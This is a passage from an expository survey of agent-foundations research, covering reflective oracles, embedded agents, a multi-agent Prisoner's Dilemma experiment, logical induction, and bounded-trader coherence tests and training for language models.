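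They also proved that a reflective oracle can be limit computable. Their procedure lists all the questions and builds partial oracles. At stage k it has answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and it checks them by running the programs for k steps. If the answers pass, it moves on to k + 1 questions and finer rounding. If no extension passes, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many alternatives, so every answer eventually settles. But limit computability sets no time limit, so the result is not yet a theorem about bounded agents.

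A reflective oracle is weaker than it looks, because it can't be used to decide whether programs halt. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer about that program, instead of asking for the answer, and then do the opposite.

### Learning an unknown game

A grain of truth is not enough when agents also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play Matching Pennies forever without knowing that it is the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win all of them by playing the opposite of its opponent's move. Neither agent experiments, because each began with a strong belief that departing from its routine would mean zero reward forever.

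Thompson sampling solves this by making the agent explore. From time to time, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. If all the agents do this in a computable game, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response tends to 1, for any positive ε.

Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three people behind the 2016 result, later wrote that the earlier work had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. In a known repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle come to play approximately like a Nash equilibrium, without deliberate exploration.

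This is odd in Matching Pennies, where the equilibrium requires both players to randomize even though a Bayesian player never strictly prefers tossing a coin to picking its best action. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had used this point to prove an impossibility result. If small random amounts shift the payoffs, two actions are almost never exactly tied, so rational players don't randomize. They must then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict.

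Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting excludes shifts by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle fills in the predictions of programs that never halt, which influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value. The mathematics is consistent, but the tie comes from the oracle the players share, so Foster and Young's objection still applies to agents without one.

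### Rules that cover only part of a sequence

The oracle is also useful to a predictor with no other agents around. Imagine a sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits, in such a way that it infinitely often gave the correct even bit a probability well short of 1. (A version rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1 does learn the rule.)

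Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that the reflective version always learns the rule for the even bits. The proof uses a second predictor that copies the reflective predictor's forecasts for the odd bits and follows the rule for the even ones. This second predictor can be computed from those forecasts, so it is one of the reflective predictor's hypotheses. No hypothesis can outperform the mixture of all the hypotheses by more than a fixed total amount, so the reflective predictor's errors on the even bits must shrink toward zero.

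The same argument works for any computable rule that sets lower and upper limits on the probability of the next bit. Let dₜ be the distance by which the forecast at step t falls outside the limits. If the true source respects the rule, then

2 E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where E is the expected value, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits, and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, for example, the forecast should miss the limits by more than 0.1 no more than about 3,500 times in an endless sequence. This does put a number on the predictor's mistakes, but it says nothing about how long each forecast takes to compute.

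### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) brought this theory closer to current AI in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Most of them work at Google, and Hutter is among them. AIXI predicts how the world will respond to its actions, but it treats those actions as coming from outside the world. The paper's embedded agents use a single model to predict both their own actions and what they will observe.

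An action can then be evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose two copies of an AI play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents in the 2015 paper follow causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about. Since neither copy can affect the other's move, both defect. Embedded agents follow evidential decision theory, which favours the action that gives the agent most reason to expect a good outcome. They cooperate, because if one cooperates, its copy almost certainly will too. Causal decision theorists object that each player would still have earned more by defecting, whatever its copy did.

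FairBot cooperates when it can prove from its opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate. An embedded agent can cooperate without seeing the code if it has learned that it and its opponent tend to act alike. A prior that favours short programs gives this belief more weight, because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two different ones.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that if embedded agents have a grain of truth, they converge to approximately best responses to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how their actions correlate with those of others. To supply the grain of truth, they extended the reflective oracle construction to embedded agents. They also proved that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor. Programs consult this universal predictor instead of asking an oracle whether a probability exceeds a threshold, and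 the predictor's hypotheses include those same programs.

They chose evidential decision theory partly because it suits foundation models, the large networks behind current AI systems. A foundation model acting as an agent predicts what comes next from a record that mixes its own actions with its observations, so it can't easily separate what an action causes from what the action indicates. In this respect it resembles an embedded agent, but the resemblance doesn't give a trained network a grain of truth about itself or its peers.

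### An experiment with small networks

Seven members of the same team then developed a trainable method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). They describe it as a practical approximation of embedded agents. A small recurrent network learns to predict its own actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts some probability towards the moves that seem to earn more. Weis and colleagues then retrain the network on the games it has played, so that it learns to predict its improved behaviour, and repeat the process.

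The task was a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 1 and mutual defection earned them nothing, while a lone defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. A learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy made of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had.

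Across 10 random seeds, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They came to defect instead when they trained only against another learner, and also when they were told at the start of each game who their opponent was. For PPI, the first of these changes also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the fixed opponents.

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to extortion, and they tested this explanation in stages. Agents trained against the fixed strategies learned to identify an opponent during a game and adapt to it. A new agent trained against one of these adaptable agents learned to exploit it by getting it to cooperate while taking a larger share of the reward. When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. On this account, agents that already know who they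 are facing don't need to adapt during the game, so an extortionist has nothing to exploit.

Weis and colleagues ran the same experiment with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard method that makes an action more likely if it earned more than expected. A2C also reached cooperation, although it doesn't predict the agent's future actions or simulate coming rounds. It was less stable in the last stage of the extortion test, where some pairs of agents drifted back to defection. Weis and colleagues state that the theory influenced the design of PPI, but the cooperation doesn't depend on the theory or require an agent to model itself, because training against varied, unidentified opponents was enough.

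## Logical induction and probabilities for unproved statements

A reflective oracle answers at once, but a reasoner without one may know a program's code exactly and still not know its output, because running the program takes too long. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. We can work out a program's output by thinking alone if it checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not if it depends on a coin toss that we didn't see.

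Probability theory can handle uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about a digit of π that nobody has calculated. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Arithmetic proves this, so in the logician's sense it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same rules require a probability of 0 that it is. They never allow 10%, which is the sensible answer for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

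The usual defence of the rules, made by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, is that people whose odds break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from anyone who hasn't, so complete safety would require knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues instead required safety only against bookmakers with limited time to calculate.

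### A stock market in theorems

Their definition has three ingredients:

- The deductive process is a program that releases a growing list of proved statements. By day n, for example, it might have released everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.
- The market gives every statement a price between $0 and $1 each day. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.
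- A trader is a betting strategy. On day n it has an amount of time polynomial in n to write a formula for how many shares to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't make the order jump.

Each day, we value a trader's cash and shares in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each statement true or false in a way that obeys the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has released so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

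Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader is never more than $50 down in any plausible world. After that it gains 50 cents a day without end, so it exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from statements that are never proved or disproved. Suppose a theory proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove either one separately. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

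### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every deductive process has a logical inductor by describing a program that computes one. The program simulates the traders and sets prices at which they can't win:

1. It lists all polynomial-time traders. To do this, it pairs every possible program with every polynomial and stops each program when it exceeds the time its polynomial allows. On day n it uses the first n traders.
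2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down any trade that could take a copy's losses past its budget in some plausible world.
3. It adds the copies into one combined trader, in which trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
4. It finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true.

With these weights, the combined trader can lose at most $2 in total. If any trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. But the fourth step limits the combined trader's total gains to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. So no trader exploits the market.

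The fourth step can be done even though the orders and today's prices depend on each other. Suppose only two traders trade on a statement. At price p, one buys 10(0.6 − p) shares and the other buys 30(0.8 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they want 30 − 40p shares, which is zero at p = 0.75. At that price the second trader buys the 1.5 shares that the first one sells. The combined trader holds nothing, so it can't gain.

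With many statements, the trader's order for one can depend on the prices of the others. The proof uses a rule that adjusts each price by the number of shares the combined trader wants, keeping it between $0 and $1. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it has a fixed point. At those prices, the combined trader buys a statement only at $1 and sells it only at $0, and it can't profit from either. The program then tries fractions as prices until it finds some close enough to the fixed point. Without continuity, a trader could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, and there might be no price at which it stopped trading.

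A trader can exploit inconsistent prices without interpreting the statements. If φ and "not not φ" have different prices, it can buy the cheaper one and sell the other. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as a key difference from ensemble methods in machine learning, which combine the predictions of several models. A trader can contribute by correcting one kind of inconsistency, without predicting anything.

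### Learning ahead of the proofs

The other properties of logical inductors follow from the criterion, usually because a trader could exploit a market that lacked them. For example, every price converges, because if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

In the limit the prices are coherent. Provable statements have probability 1, refutable statements have probability 0, and if two statements can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Statements that the theory can neither prove nor refute have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

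Logical inductors learn patterns among theorems before the proofs arrive. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability a logical inductor assigns to φ on day n. If a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. It is much easier to get each theorem right eventually, since a program could give every sentence probability 0 and switch to 1 when it finds a proof.

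For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general. The theory can prove it for each input n by running the program, which might take until day 2ⁿ. For all large enough n, the inductor still gives the claim for input n a probability close to 1 by day n. It also learns to make the probabilities of the three possible outputs add up to about 1, even while it can't tell which is right.

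Some sequences of statements have no pattern that a fast program can find. For example, let φₙ be the statement "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) grows too quickly for the digits to be calculated in practice. Suppose a tenth of these statements are true, and the proportion is still a tenth in any selection that a polynomial-time rule can make, even using the market's prices. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 10% as n grows. The price of each individual statement still converges to 0 or 1 over time.

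MIRI already had simple methods for learning patterns in what is provable and for learning statistical patterns, but the two kinds of method seemed incompatible. Garrabrant developed logical induction while looking for one method that could do both.

### Trusting later beliefs

A logical inductor can also price statements about its own prices. One example is "on day n, this statement will cost less than 80 cents". Traders buy it if it costs less than 80 cents, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise, because it is then false. As n grows, the price on day n tends to 80 cents, and no polynomial-time trader can find a bias to profit from.

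We might want a reasoner to trust its later beliefs, so that given that it will later give φ a probability above p, it gives φ a probability of at least p now. This rule fails if φ is the statement that the reasoner will later give φ a probability below 50%. Given that the later probability will be above 50%, φ is false, so the reasoner should give it a probability of 0, but the rule requires at least 50%.

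Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the sharp condition with a weight w. The weight is 0 if the later probability is p or less and 1 if it is at least p + δ, for some small positive δ, and it rises in a straight line in between. Their self-trust theorem says that, up to an error that vanishes as n grows,

Eₙ[φ · w] ≥ p · Eₙ[w],

where Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n and φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. If w is 1 whenever the later probability will be above 95%, for example, this says that φ is at least 95% likely in those cases.

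For the paradoxical φ, let p be 0.5 and δ be 0.01. The later probability will be extremely close to 50%, and even if it is 50.001%, w is only 0.001. Both sides of the inequality are then almost zero, so any difference between them falls within the error term and there is no contradiction.

Logical induction allows some of the trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for an agent that relies on proof. A logical inductor learns to trust its later probabilities without proving them sound. It also learns to believe that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. So it could become nearly sure that a successor won't find a proof of 115 ≤ 100 before turning on the pump. But it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length.

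The self-trust theorem is only about the inductor's own later probabilities. A successor might have different goals or make poor decisions even with accurate beliefs, so Demski and colleagues needed further assumptions about choice in their work on tiling.

### Guarantees without deadlines

All of these guarantees are about the long run. We could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of days with bad prices doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. Guarantees that something happens "by day n" also apply only from some unknown day onwards.

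Also, no program can work out in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for each theorem and each ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. We could then test any statement by searching for a proof while also checking whether, for some ε, its price is ever at or below 1 − ε after the named day. The price of an unprovable statement converges to a limit below 1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. This would decide which statements are provable, which no program can do.

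Garrabrant and colleagues don't give their algorithm's running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. The algorithm can't focus on the statements that matter for a decision, determine whether more computation is worthwhile, or choose an action.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, proved that no program can compute fully coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic. If a program could, we could go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above zero. This would give a consistent list that includes every theorem of Peano arithmetic and decides every sentence. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

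Mercier and colleagues also show that coherent probabilities can be limit computable. Logical induction is an example, though they don't discuss it. An inductor's daily prices are computable but not fully coherent. They converge to prices that are coherent but only limit computable, and no better algorithm could make those limiting prices computable.

Mercier and colleagues consider limit computability unsatisfactory because we never know how close an approximation is to its limit. They would like a middle ground, with computable probabilities that are updated as more logical facts are learned. The daily prices of a logical inductor are a candidate, but they also converge at an unknown rate, so the same objection applies.

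### From beliefs to decisions and explanations

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to choosing actions, which logical induction does not cover. The agent faces a series of choices, and each of its hypotheses recommends an option and promises a reward. Roughly, the agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow the ones whose promised rewards materialize. If it can repeatedly buy a ticket that pays $1 when an unpredictable digit of π is a 7, it learns to value the ticket at 10 cents. The theory also covers games between such agents. Like those of logical induction, its guarantees are about the long run.

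The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, wanted estimates based on explicit arguments, whereas the price in a logical inductor combines the trades of a huge number of strategies and comes without an explanation. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a "heuristic estimator" that would take arguments as input, much as a proof checker takes a proof, and revise its estimate as more arguments came in. It would treat quantities as independent until an argument showed a connection.

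About 1 in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If n being prime were independent of n + 2 being prime, both would be prime about 1 time in 190. But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 127. Each step gives a reason that somebody can check but that isn't a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a general estimator should have, found that no existing candidate had them all, and left finding an estimator that does as an open problem.

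Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a narrower version of the question in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models* (2024). They estimated the probability of language model outputs too rare to turn up in random samples. Searching for inputs that trigger the output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both beat plain sampling. The two methods estimate particular probabilities in small models and are not general heuristic estimators.

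### Dutch books against language models

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies bounded traders directly to language models and cites logical induction as a source of the idea. Its traders are limited by how many logically related claims they can bet on at once, rather than by their running time. If a model gives a claim a probability of 70% under one wording of a question and 55% under another, a trader can buy at 55 cents, sell at 70, and keep 15 cents whether or not the claim is true.

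Dragonevskiy tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 600 groups of related claims. Before the test, he decided that a median guaranteed profit below 0.05 in every model would mean the incoherence was too small to matter. The highest median was 0.024, so by this standard the models were already coherent enough when the question format stayed the same.

A later analysis of the data found more exploitable inconsistency between question formats. Bets that combined Russian yes/no questions with English true/false questions guaranteed an average profit of 0.151 per unit staked against a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The profit was 0.021 against the 3-billion version and 0.064 against the 7-billion version, so consistency did not improve steadily with model size.

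Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model with a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on pairs of claims. For a claim and its negation, this reduced the typical violation to 0.003, compared with 0.331 after ordinary training. But in two of the four runs, the model's probabilities stopped tracking which claims were true. One way to satisfy the penalty was to give every claim a probability of 50%, which is coherent but does not distinguish true claims from false ones.

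That trick would fail in a logical inductor, because traders there also profit when the deductive process settles a statement. Dragonevskiy's traders earn only the profit they can guarantee whatever the facts are, so he added a penalty for wrong probabilities on known facts. Over ten runs, the typical violation for negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 under ordinary training. The average profit between formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041, and accuracy on new facts rose from 83.2% to 84.8%. The penalty alone did not reduce the profit between formats, so that improvement came from the trader.

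The results were weaker at 7 billion parameters. Training eliminated the measured violations for negations, but the runs failed the accuracy and stability tests that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Changing the settings prevented the collapses in four further runs, too few to show that the fix is reliable. Even before training, this model was almost certain of most of its answers, so some of its apparent coherence probably came from overconfidence.

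The idea of bounded traders has shaped a working training method, but the theorems of logical induction don't apply to the models it produces. The method also doesn't stop a model from inventing facts. Dragonevskiy points out that purely logical bets can't exploit someone who coherently believes the earth is flat.
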